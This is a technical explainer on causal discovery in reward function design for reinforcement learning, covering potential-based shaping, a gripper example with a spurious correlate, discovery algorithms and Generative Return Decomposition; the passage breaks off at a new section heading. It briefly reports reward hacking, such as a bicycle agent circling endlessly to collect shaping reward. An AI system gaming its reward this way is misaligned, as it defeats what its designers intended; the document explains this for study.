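# Causal discovery in the design of reward functions for reinforcement learning

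## Reward functions, causal graphs and what causal discovery can infer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from numerical feedback on what it does. The reward function produces this feedback, and in most applications a person writes it. That person has to decide which measurable things to reward, but the things that correlate with success in recorded data often don't cause it. Causal discovery, a family of statistical methods that infer from data which variables influence which others, should help with this decision, and researchers have tried it in several ways. How much it can help depends on how a reward function affects a learning agent and on what a discovery algorithm can infer from data.

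### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s' | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. One run of the process from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

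return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return.

The agent can learn what its designer wants only through the reward function. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it. Taken literally, this means a robot arm gets a reward of 1 when the object is in the box and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, and Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, explain that the agent can then hardly tell which of its many actions deserve credit. The arm has to reach for, grasp and place the object before it earns any reward, and an untrained arm may never do all three.

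Designers therefore write dense rewards, which are nonzero at most steps. A dense reward for the arm might add up the hand's closeness to the object, the closing of the fingers and the object's height, and subtract energy use, with a weight on each term. Designers can easily end up with two terms that measure nearly the same thing, which counts it twice, or with a term that is irrelevant to the task.

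Dense rewards can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent obtains high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In a famous case reported in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in which each step gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises the reward for a step forward to 2 but leaves the reward for a step back at −1. Each trip forward and back then gives a total reward of 1, so without discounting an agent can accumulate unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

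### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward function to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, although the designer cares only about R. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the task as it was. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, for instance minus the distance to the goal. The bonus

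F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

then leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The reason is a cancellation. Write out the discounted sum of the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The last term is zero if the designer sets the potential of terminal states to zero. In a task that never ends, it tends to zero because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions don't affect. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking.

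Shaping also leaves the best action in each state unchanged. If Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s, shaping changes it to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number for every action. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the way to the goal still add 3 for a step forward but now subtract 3 for a step back, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

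*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse, which is that for any F without the potential form, there are some transition function and some reward function under which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this shows only that no other form is safe for all possible dynamics, and a particular bonus may do no damage in a particular environment. Readers sometimes take the converse to mean that every other bonus is harmful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the result to characterise all transformations of a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

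The choice of Φ can affect how quickly the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates come from Φ. Φ therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow learning. The ideal potential would be the true optimal value of each state, but as Memarian and colleagues point out, that is what the agent is trying to learn.

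Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the guess matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava, and could see only the area around it. A potential based on the shortest walkable path made it learn faster than the sparse reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance brought no detectable gain and more than doubled the deaths in the lava early in training, because the formula rewards stepping into lava. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is zero, while the potentials elsewhere are negative. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earns about +0.5 and the best step towards the goal about +0.12. The shaping rewards still cancel over the whole episode, and dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training responds to single steps. In a control condition that rewarded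 every rise in potential without penalizing falls, as the bicycle's reward did, the agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

In reward design, the theorem leaves the choice of Φ to the designer and guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward R. If R rewards the wrong behavior, potential-based shaping preserves the wrong optimum.

### Seeing and doing: a gripper that vibrates

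Defining "the wrong things" requires a language for causes, and the usual one is the structural causal model. In the definition Deng and colleagues use, it consists of the variables under study, outside influences that supply the randomness, a probability distribution over those influences, and one equation per variable. Each equation computes a variable from its parents, which are the variables that directly influence it, and from its own outside influence. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child.

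We use a small invented example throughout, with its causal structure given. A robot gripper either has a firm grip on an object (G = 1) or does not (G = 0), with equal probability. The lift L equals G with probability 0.9, since a firm grip sometimes slips and a loose one sometimes holds. The hand's vibration V equals G with probability 0.8, because a loaded motor tends to hum. The attempt succeeds exactly when the object lifts. The causal arrows are G → L → success and G → V.

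Now suppose that an engineer has a log of past attempts and looks for signals worth rewarding. When the hand vibrates, the grip is firm with probability 0.8, so

P(success | V = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and by the same sum P(success | V = 0) = 0.26. Vibration nearly triples the success rate in the log. It is also available at every moment and cheap to measure, and it looks like a fine candidate for a dense reward.

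An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model this means striking out the variable's own equation and putting a constant in its place, while all other equations stay as they are. The notation is do(V = 1). Once the robot shakes its hand deliberately, vibration no longer carries any news about the grip, which is firm half the time as before:

P(success | do(V = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

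| | seen at 1 | seen at 0 | set to 1 | set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate by vibration V | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success rate by grip G | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Vibration is a spurious correlate because it predicts success in the data but does not influence it. Grip does both. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) places questions about prediction and influence on separate levels, "seeing" and "doing", with a third level for questions about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Designing a reward function requires answers at the level of doing, because training changes behaviour, but the logged data are from the level of seeing.

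A false belief about causes does the most harm when the engineer puts the signal directly into the reward with a large weight. Suppose that on each attempt the robot can either firm up its grip or shake its hand. If vibration is the whole reward, shaking earns 1 for certain and gripping earns 0.8 on average, so training produces a robot that shakes its hand and lifts the object half the time, when it could have lifted it nine times in ten. If the reward is success plus w times vibration, shaking earns 0.5 + w on average and gripping earns 0.9 + 0.8w, so shaking earns more only when w exceeds 2. If the engineer uses vibration only as a shaping potential, with Φ = V, it cannot change the optimal policy, though it might slow learning.

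### What data can reveal about a graph

The engineer did not have the causal graph, only the log. Getting from one to the other requires assumptions that tie arrows to statistics.

Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of all variables it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once its parents are known. In the gripper, vibration does not help predict the lift once the grip is known. With a firm grip, the lift succeeds with probability 0.9 whether or not the hand vibrates. Deng and colleagues note that the condition follows when the outside influences on the variables are independent of one another. It fails if there is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two recorded variables. Grip would be a hidden confounder of vibration and lift if the log did not record it.

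Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, so no two influences cancel exactly. Exact copies also violate faithfulness. Success is a copy of lift, so once success is known, grip gives no further information about lift, even though an arrow joins grip and lift. The search for a graph must therefore treat lift and success as one variable, as the rest of the example does.

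With both assumptions, as *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) explains, two variables are independent given a third set exactly when the graph separates them, and an algorithm can reason backwards from independence to structure. It can rarely get all the way. Three different graphs imply that V and L are dependent but become independent given G:

- V ← G → L, the true one, in which grip causes both;
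- V → G → L, in which vibration tightens the grip and the grip lifts the object;
- V ← G ← L, in which lifting firms up the grip and the grip makes the hand hum.

These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that encode the same conditional independencies, so no amount of passive data on these variables can distinguish them by conditional independencies alone. The right reward depends on which graph is correct. Under the second graph, P(success | do(V = 1)) is 0.74, and rewarding the robot for vibrating would be sensible. The effect of vibration is not identifiable here, meaning that the data distribution and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

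One pattern that does reveal the direction of its arrows is the collider, X → Z ← Y, in which two independent causes share an effect and become dependent once the effect is known. If a firm grip and a light object both help the lift, then a successful lift with a loose grip suggests that the object was light. Chains and forks don't produce this pattern of dependence, so most algorithms place their first arrowheads by finding colliders.

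### How the algorithms search

Constraint-based methods test for independence and keep the graphs that are consistent with the results. The PC algorithm (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if some set of other variables makes the pair independent. It then looks for colliders among the remaining lines, as *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes, and uses them to orient as many lines as it can. On the gripper log, PC would delete the line between V and L, find no collider and return V – G – L with no arrowheads. PC assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders and no cycles. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) uses the same kind of tests but allows for hidden confounders and selection bias, and as a result it returns fewer definite edges, according to *Algorithmic Blindness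 in Large Language Models* (2026). If the grip column is missing from the log, PC joins V and L with a line that, under its assumptions, can only mean direct influence, whereas FCI's output allows for an unrecorded cause of both.

Score-based methods score candidate graphs by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and search for the highest score. Greedy Equivalence Search, or GES, starts from an empty graph, repeatedly adds the edge that improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges the same way. It searches over equivalence classes rather than individual graphs because all graphs in a class get the same score. The true gripper graph needs five numbers to specify its probabilities. Adding an arrow from vibration to lift raises that to seven without improving the fit beyond chance, so the penalty rules it out. The rival graph V → G → L also needs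 five numbers and fits equally well, so scoring can't distinguish it from the true graph any more than testing can. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) cites experiments in which GES was more accurate than PC across various sample sizes, but states that no general ranking of the two approaches exists.

Continuous optimisation replaces the search through separate graphs by an adjustment of real numbers. The motive, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) puts it, is the super-exponential growth in the number of possible graphs: there are 25 on three variables, 543 on four and over four quintillion on ten. NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, collects the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables in a matrix W and minimises the error of prediction plus a penalty that pushes weak arrows to zero, subject to

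h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here W∘W squares each entry, which makes it non-negative. The matrix exponential adds up the powers of that matrix, and the diagonal of the k-th power holds the total weight of all routes that return to their starting point in k steps. The trace sums the diagonal, and it equals d exactly when no such routes exist, which means the graph has no cycles. Because h is smooth, the gradient methods that train neural networks can enforce this condition. DAGMA, a later variant, expresses the same requirement through a log-determinant, which *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) credits with more stable learning. Both methods return a graph in which every edge has a direction, but those directions can be trusted only if further assumptions single out one graph from the equivalence class. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* adds that such methods lack theoretical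 guarantees and can be brittle even on simulated data.

Some assumptions do identify a single graph. If each variable is a linear function of its parents plus noise that is not bell-shaped, or a non-linear function plus independent noise, a model of that form generally fits the data only in the true causal direction. *Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists these function-based methods as a third family, besides testing and scoring. They rely on an assumption about the form of the mechanism, which the data may not support.

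### What time and action add

Data from a decision process suit causal discovery better than an ordinary table does, because the records are in time order. The future cannot cause the past, so any arrow between a variable at step t − 1 and a variable at step t points forward. If there are also no effects within a single step and no hidden confounders, the direction of every arrow is known. Each variable's parents are then one step back, and tests are needed only to identify which of the earlier variables they are. The reward is a node in the same graph, and the state and action variables with arrows into it are its causal parents. In the gripper example, lift is the only causal parent of the reward, grip is a more distant cause, and vibration is not a cause.

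Time order does not fully determine the causal graph. Sensors often sample more slowly than events happen, so if grip, vibration and lift all change between two readings, the changes appear in the same row and their order is lost. Time order also does not rule out hidden confounders. If the grip column is missing and vibration begins a moment before the object rises, the order permits an arrow from vibration to lift, and the data show a strong dependence. An algorithm that assumes there are no hidden confounders will draw that arrow, and the correct timing makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

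An agent's own actions can reveal more about causal structure than the engineer's log, because the agent can intervene. Cai and colleagues treat a random action as an intervention on a state variable, which can change that variable's effects but not its causes. Their agent alternates between intervening to update the causal graph and using the graph to rule out actions that cannot matter for the task. The method still assumes that there are no hidden confounders, and the graph narrows the choice of actions without changing the reward. A gripper that shook its hand at random for a few hundred attempts would learn that shaking leaves its success rate at one half. But it must be able to set the variable in question, and running that many trials must be practical. Someone must also still be checking success, because a robot already training on a reward for vibration alone gets no signal from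 that reward that the object is still on the table.

### Where a graph can enter a reward function

A causal graph can contribute to a reward in three ways. First, if the agent sees only a total reward at the end of an episode, knowing which state and action variables affect the reward at each step helps to reconstruct the rewards for individual steps. Second, the graph can supply bonus terms that reward the agent for influencing variables upstream of success, such as grip. Third, it can guide the choice of terms, for example by removing vibration from the list before training begins. A separate line of research does the reverse, using reinforcement learning to search for causal graphs, with the graph's score as the agent's reward.

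## Recovering step-by-step rewards from a delayed total

In many tasks, nobody can score individual steps. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, give the example of a program that designs a molecule by modifying its structure many times, where only the finished molecule can be evaluated. The gripper would have the same problem if it made a few hundred attempts in a shift and received only a total count of lifted objects at the end.

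Reward redistribution replaces the delayed total with step rewards that add up to the same return, so any standard algorithm can train on them. Most methods assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the state and action at that step. This assumption suits returns such as the distance run or the number of objects lifted, but not a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole episode. Even when it holds, an episode of 1,000 steps gives only one equation for 1,000 unknown rewards. The problem is manageable only because the same reward function applies at every step of every episode, so many episodes together constrain it. A causal graph could constrain the reward function further by limiting which variables it may depend on.

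### Predecessors without a causal graph

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict the final return from the episode so far. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. When the gripper's hand starts to vibrate, the forecast of a successful lift rises from 0.5 to 0.74, so the robot receives 0.24. If the lift then fails, the forecast drops to zero and the robot loses 0.74, which leaves the correct total of zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that, without discounting, this kind of redistribution preserves the optimal policies. They also showed that in the ideal redistribution the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent never has to wait for the consequences of an action. But the method can still reward a spurious correlate along the way, as it does with vibration here. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026)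 describes RUDDER as a statistical solution that approximates causal structure without identifying it.

Randomized return decomposition, the method of Ren and colleagues, fits a reward function r̂ directly by least squares:

L = E[(R − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Here R is the return and the sum runs over the episode. Computing the whole sum for every update takes a lot of computation, so the method samples 64 of the 1,000 steps and scales up their total. As a side effect, the sampling penalizes rewards that vary a lot within an episode. If only one step is sampled, each state-action pair gets the average return per step of the episodes that contain it. In most of the test environments, with 30 runs each, the version with the penalty learned faster than a version that corrected for it. Ren and colleagues call the problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer returns than steps and many reward functions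 fit the returns. The penalty leads to a smooth one. The penalty has no causal justification, and every state variable remains an input.

### How Generative Return Decomposition works

In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) added a causal graph to the least-squares approach and called the result Generative Return Decomposition (GRD). They start from a dynamic Bayesian network, a causal graph whose pattern of arrows repeats at every time step. Its nodes are the individual state and action variables, the unseen reward of each step, and the return. Arrows may run from the states and actions at step t to the states at step t + 1 and to the reward rₜ. Every reward has an arrow into the return. They assume this template and use GRD to discover which of the permitted arrows exist.

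It represents them by binary masks, lists of zeros and ones with one entry per possible arrow:

rₜ = g(Cˢʳ ⊙ sₜ, Cᵃʳ ⊙ aₜ, noise)

R = Σ γᵗ⁻¹rₜ

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask Cˢʳ removes the corresponding state variable from the reward function g. The ones in Cˢʳ and Cᵃʳ mark the causal parents of the reward. Two more masks do the same for the dynamics, each with one column per next-state variable.

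GRD learns the masks by gradient descent, together with the neural networks that use them, instead of running independence tests. This approach is similar to NOTEARS, but GRD needs no constraint against cycles because time order already rules them out. GRD stores a probability for each possible arrow. During training, it draws a zero or a one from that probability using Gumbel-softmax, a sampling technique that lets gradients pass through a random yes-or-no choice. When it computes rewards for the policy, it keeps the arrows with a probability of at least 0.5.

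Three loss terms drive the training. The reward loss is the least-squares loss again, with masked inputs and a discount factor:

L_rew = E[(R − Σ γᵗ⁻¹r̂ₜ)²]

The dynamics loss measures how badly the model predicts each variable i of the next state from the variables that the masks let through:

L_dyn = E[−Σᵢ log P(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | masked sₜ, masked aₜ)]

The sparsity penalty works on the probabilities of the arrows themselves:

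L_reg = λ₁ Σ log P(state → reward) + λ₂ Σ log P(action → reward) + three terms for the arrows into the next state

Minimising the logarithm of an arrow's probability lowers that probability, so an arrow remains only if the model predicts noticeably worse without it. Because of the logarithm, this downward pressure is strongest on arrows that are already improbable and almost zero on arrows that are nearly certain.

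GRD uses the dynamics model to find the arrows between state variables, from which it builds a reduced state for the policy. The model plays no direct part in choosing actions. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduced state as all variables that affect the reward directly or indirectly, but their formula includes only the parents of the reward and the parents of those parents. If motor current determined grip, grip determined lift, and lift affected the reward, the formula would keep lift and grip but drop motor current, even though an agent planning two steps ahead would need it.

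Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, then trains the policy on r̂ₜ instead of the delayed reward. The masks, reward model and policy train at the same time on the same growing store of episodes.

### What the identifiability proof establishes

Zhang and colleagues state a proposition that the step rewards, the reward function, the dynamics and all the masks are identifiable. This is a strong claim for a problem that others call ill-posed. Some of its assumptions stand in the proposition, others in the description of the model, and those in the last item below only in the appendix:

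- The data contain all states, all actions and the return of each episode, but no step rewards.
- The return is the discounted sum of the step rewards, and each reward and each next state depends only on the present state and action, plus independent noise.
- There are no hidden confounders, and no state variable affects another within the same step.
- The graph, the reward function and the dynamics stay the same over time.
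- The Markov condition and faithfulness hold.
- The noise is additive, and the reward function and the dynamics are weighted sums of basis functions, which might be powers or products of the state variables.

The proof turns the problem into a linear regression. Write φ(s, a) for the list of basis functions and W for their weights. Adding up the rewards of an episode gives

R = W · Σ φ(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ noise

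so each episode is one data point, with the return as outcome and the episode totals of the basis functions as predictors. The proof then adds a weight-decay term, ½λ‖W‖², to the squared error, sets the derivative to zero and obtains

W = (λI + ZZᵀ)⁻¹ZR

where Z has one column of totals per episode and R now lists the returns. From this closed form the proof concludes that W, and with it the causal structure, "can be identified from the observed data".

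The conclusion does not follow. For any positive λ, the matrix λI + ZZᵀ is invertible whatever the data are, so the penalty makes the formula give a single answer even when the data are compatible with many. Identifiability requires ZZᵀ itself to be invertible, which means that no combination of the basis functions with at least one nonzero weight totals zero in every episode. The proposition does not include this condition.

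Suppose every episode passes through state A and then state B, and the undiscounted return is always 1. Step rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all fit the data perfectly, so the data don't determine the rewards. They don't determine the graph either, because under (½, ½) the reward doesn't depend on the state. If the basis functions are indicators for A and B, each of n episodes contributes the totals (1, 1), so ZZᵀ is singular and the penalised formula sets both weights to n/(2n + λ), or about ½. If the true rewards are (1, 0), more episodes of this kind will never correct the estimate.

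Under a strict reading, faithfulness excludes this case. The state at the first step is always A, and a constant is statistically independent of every other variable. So if the graph has an arrow from the state to the reward, the data contain an independence that the graph doesn't imply.

But a little variation restores faithfulness without removing the ambiguity. Suppose the state is the gripper's height, which varies between 0 and 1 metre at the first step (h₁) and between 1 and 2 metres at the second (h₂), and that h₂ tends to be higher when h₁ is. The reward at each step is the height plus some noise, and the gripper also earns a bonus of 1 at one of the steps. If the bonus is for being below 1 metre, the expected rewards are h₁ + 1 and h₂. If it is for being above 1 metre, they are h₁ and h₂ + 1. The expected return is h₁ + h₂ + 1 either way. Every variable now varies, the dependences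 are those that the graph implies, and none of the listed assumptions excludes the case. A short enough list of basis functions would exclude it, but the proof doesn't limit the list.

Discounting only partly helps to distinguish between sets of step rewards. With γ = 0.99, step rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give returns of 1 and 0.99, which can be told apart if returns are recorded exactly, but (1, 0) and (0, 1/0.99) both give a return of 1. In any case, the proof leaves γ out "for simplicity", and the experiments set it to 1.

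A separate problem is that the last part of the proof recovers the masks from conditional independence, as if the rewards of individual steps were observed. For the ordinary setting, where these rewards are observed, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a state variable is a parent of the reward exactly if the two remain dependent given all the other state and action variables. In GRD's setting one would have to test against the return instead, which works only if each variable varies independently enough of the rest of the episode.

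As long as every episode passes through both heights once, the two bonus rules rank all policies the same, and the ambiguity between them does not harm training. But if the gripper learns to stay low for both steps, one rule gives the bonus twice and the other doesn't give it at all. GRD keeps fitting its reward model to new episodes, so the first such episode would reveal a wrong guess. The ambiguity is more serious for anyone who stops collecting data or treats the masks as an explanation of the task.

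### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to run, hop, swim, reach or stand up. The simulator computes a reward at every step, but the researchers withheld these rewards and gave the agent only their sum at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They compared GRD with two versions of randomized return decomposition and with uniform redistribution, running each method with five random seeds. They left out RUDDER, saying that these baselines had already outperformed it.

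GRD performed best on all eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane, it scored about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best baseline. On the four-legged Ant, it scored about 6,500, compared with 6,000. Its advantage was less consistent on three tasks in which a robot arm locks a door, pushes a puck around a wall, or picks up the puck and places it. Zhang and colleagues report success rates on these tasks "comparable or better" than those of randomized return decomposition.

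Part of the gain comes from the reduced state. When the experimenters kept the learned rewards but gave the policy the full state, scores fell on every task, even though the policy had more information. None of the baselines selects variables, so comparing against them shows that selection helps, but not whether it has to be causal. In these simulators, causal and predictive selection would usually pick the same variables, because the relevant variables are mostly recorded and a variable that predicts the return once all the others are known is usually a parent of the reward.

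The noise test on Ant has a similar limit. Ant's state has 111 variables, but the task uses only about the first 27. During evaluation, the experimenters added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 to the unused variables. GRD's scores stayed level while the baselines' scores fell, which confirms that the reduced state had dropped the unused variables. But variables unrelated to the task are the easiest to drop. The test did not include spurious correlates such as the gripper's vibration, which carry real information about success.

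The graph learned for Ant contained redundant edges from some state variables to unused variables of the next state. Zhang and colleagues point out that these did no harm, since the unused variables had no edges to the reward and the policy never received them. They also count it in the method's favour that all eight action variables kept their edges to the reward, because every motor command reduces Ant's reward. However, the appendix lists λ₂, the penalty on edges from actions to the reward, as zero for Ant, which weakens this evidence because no penalty encouraged the removal of those edges.

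How many arrows survive depends on the penalty weights, which a person chooses. For Swimmer, a chain of three links that moves through a fluid, Zhang and colleagues varied λ₁, the weight on arrows from the state to the reward, and recorded the scores after a million steps:

| λ₁ | Final score | Spread across runs | Share of state variables with an arrow into the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | ±25 | 0.78 |
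| 0.000003 | 220 | ±102 | 0.50 |
| 0.000005 | 262 | ±94 | 0.66 |
| 0.00005 | 158 | ±90 | 0.17 |

A moderate penalty raised the score by about 100 points, and a penalty ten times stronger erased the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward model having too few variables left to represent the goal. The two middle rows are too close to rank, given how widely the runs differed, and the higher-scoring one has the denser graph. The method doesn't indicate the right λ₁ beforehand, so one has to train at several values and compare scores. A designer who has only delayed returns would need a full training run for each comparison.

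The listed setting for Swimmer in the main experiments was 0.0000001, weaker than any of the positive values in the table. The published graph for Swimmer shows arrows from every state variable and every action variable into the reward. This may be correct, because Swimmer is rewarded for forward movement and its position is not among the state variables, so any joint that affects the movement can count as a direct cause relative to the recorded variables. Even so, the graph does not help anyone decide which variables to leave out, because it includes every permitted arrow into the reward.

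### Whose reward the graph describes

The programmers of these benchmarks wrote a reward function for each task, typically forward speed minus a penalty for motor commands. The experimenters hid its values, and GRD estimated them from their sums. In Ant, the estimates tracked the hidden values closely. When GRD succeeds, it therefore recovers the causal parents of an existing reward. It does not produce a new specification and cannot improve the old one. If the total at the end of the gripper's shift counted the attempts in which the hand vibrated, GRD would correctly identify vibration as the causal parent of the reward.

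Recovering step-by-step rewards is still useful when someone can judge whole episodes but not single steps. A designer who trusts the total gets a denser training signal and, if the masks are correct, a list of what the total depends on. An unexpected entry on that list might show that the total measures the wrong thing, though a person would have to notice it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of their method. It assumes that the reward function and graph don't change over time, it may fail when there are hidden confounders, and it hasn't yet been extended to tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

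### Factors written by a language model

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object that GRD only selects elements of the state and gives them no meaning. A mask might keep 40 of a humanoid's 376 state variables without indicating which aspect of standing up they measure. People judge performance by a few such aspects, and Qu and colleagues use a language model to name them.

Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of each state variable. The model writes five candidate programs that compute evaluation factors from a state and an action, and then merges them into one. LaRe runs the merged program on random states and returns any error messages to the model until the code works. Without this check, between 0 and 40 per cent of the programs ran, depending on the task. A small network f then learns, from the returns alone, how to turn the factors φ into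 a reward:

L = E[(R − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²]

The language model thus supplies the structure, and the data determine only how much each factor raises or lowers the reward. LaRe does not discover a causal graph or test any causal claims.

The case for it rests on the knowledge about the world encoded in language models. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that has to find a hidden button to open a door, with a light switch closer than the button. Early in training, the agent often turns on the light, so the light is on in many of the episodes in which the door opens, and a model fitted to returns may start to assign reward to turning on the light. A language model can identify the light as irrelevant from the variable names. The same knowledge would probably lead it to remove vibration from the gripper's list.

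In experiments on four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds, LaRe outperformed randomized return decomposition and other non-causal methods. On the humanoid stand-up task, it replaced 376 state variables with five or six factors, and the average correlation of an input with the true reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49. On HalfCheetah, the average error of the estimated step rewards was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for plain least squares and 10.7 for the unbiased version of randomized return decomposition. LaRe also did better than a variant in which the language model wrote the whole reward function, so fitting the weights to returns helped. It again beat the baselines on a new task, designed to rule out that GPT-4o was just remembering the benchmarks, in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle while avoiding obstacles.

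On some tasks, agents trained with LaRe outperformed agents trained on the simulator's own step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which the simulator's reward leaves out. Since both agents are scored on the simulator's reward, the result shows that the factors made learning easier, but not that they describe the task better.

GRD was not among the baselines, so the experiments do not show which method is better. Each has a theoretical advantage. Qu and colleagues prove that fewer factors give a tighter bound on the error of the estimated reward, assuming the true reward is a function of those factors. But if the language model leaves out a causal parent, fitting cannot recover it, whereas GRD starts from all the variables and might find it. The bound is also weaker than GRD's proposition. It weights each error by how much information the episodes contain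 about it, so an ambiguity like that of the two heights gets almost no weight.

Checking that the code runs also doesn't show that it is correct. In Qu and colleagues' humanoid example, one factor is supposed to measure whether the torso is upright. It computes 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of four orientation numbers, which form a unit quaternion, a standard encoding of rotation. The factor therefore takes its highest value, 0, when the torso is upright and facing its starting direction, but also when the torso is exactly upside down. The mistake may have done no harm, because the fitted network can give such a factor little weight and torso height is another of the factors. It would still mislead someone reading the factors as an explanation of the reward.

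### Newer redistribution methods

*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's ideal redistribution to language models that reason in text before answering. The only feedback is whether the final answer is correct. The method divides this reward among segments of the reasoning according to how each one changes the expected outcome, and it uses no causal graph.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward along a graph of explanations. An event that explains the outcome receives reward even if it happened hundreds of steps earlier, and if a still earlier event explains that one, part of the reward moves back to it. The procedure changes when the agent receives reward but not how much it receives in total. However, conserving the total is a weak check on the explanations, since step rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total.

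In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), the agent decides when to send people suggestions to be active. It makes 12 decisions a week and receives one reward for the week. The researchers drew the causal graph themselves as a hypothesis. In it, a suggestion can help by changing how people expect to feel about exercise and how much they move, but it can also do harm by reducing their engagement. The agent can observe these intermediate variables after each decision, and the method uses them to divide the weekly reward among the 12 decisions. GRD's setting lacks such measurements between the action and the total reward. Whether these are the right variables to use depends on whether the researchers' graph is correct. If a change in expected feelings did not lead to more activity, a suggestion could earn credit for improving how someone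 expects to feel about exercise even though it had no effect on how much they exercised.

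## Bonus rewards built from a discovered causal graph

Reward redistribution needs returns that differ between episodes. An agent that almost never succeeds gets a return of zero in nearly every episode, which leaves nothing to divide among the steps. Nguyen, Le and Venkatesh (2024), in *Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks where success is this rare. In one task, the agent has to move a ball away from a door, pick up a key, open the door and pick up a blue box in the room behind it. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up the box and nothing for the earlier steps. After 2 million steps, the standard learning algorithm PPO averaged 0.09.

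Designers often respond to sparse rewards by adding a bonus for novelty. A count-based bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same situation, and random network distillation gives a larger bonus for observations that a network predicts badly. Such bonuses can lead the agent to explore every corner of the first room, although only the ball, the key and the door matter. They also fail when the agent finds a "noisy TV", a source of random images that always look new. Designers could use a causal graph to direct the bonus to the steps that lead to the goal.

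### How VACERL finds its graph

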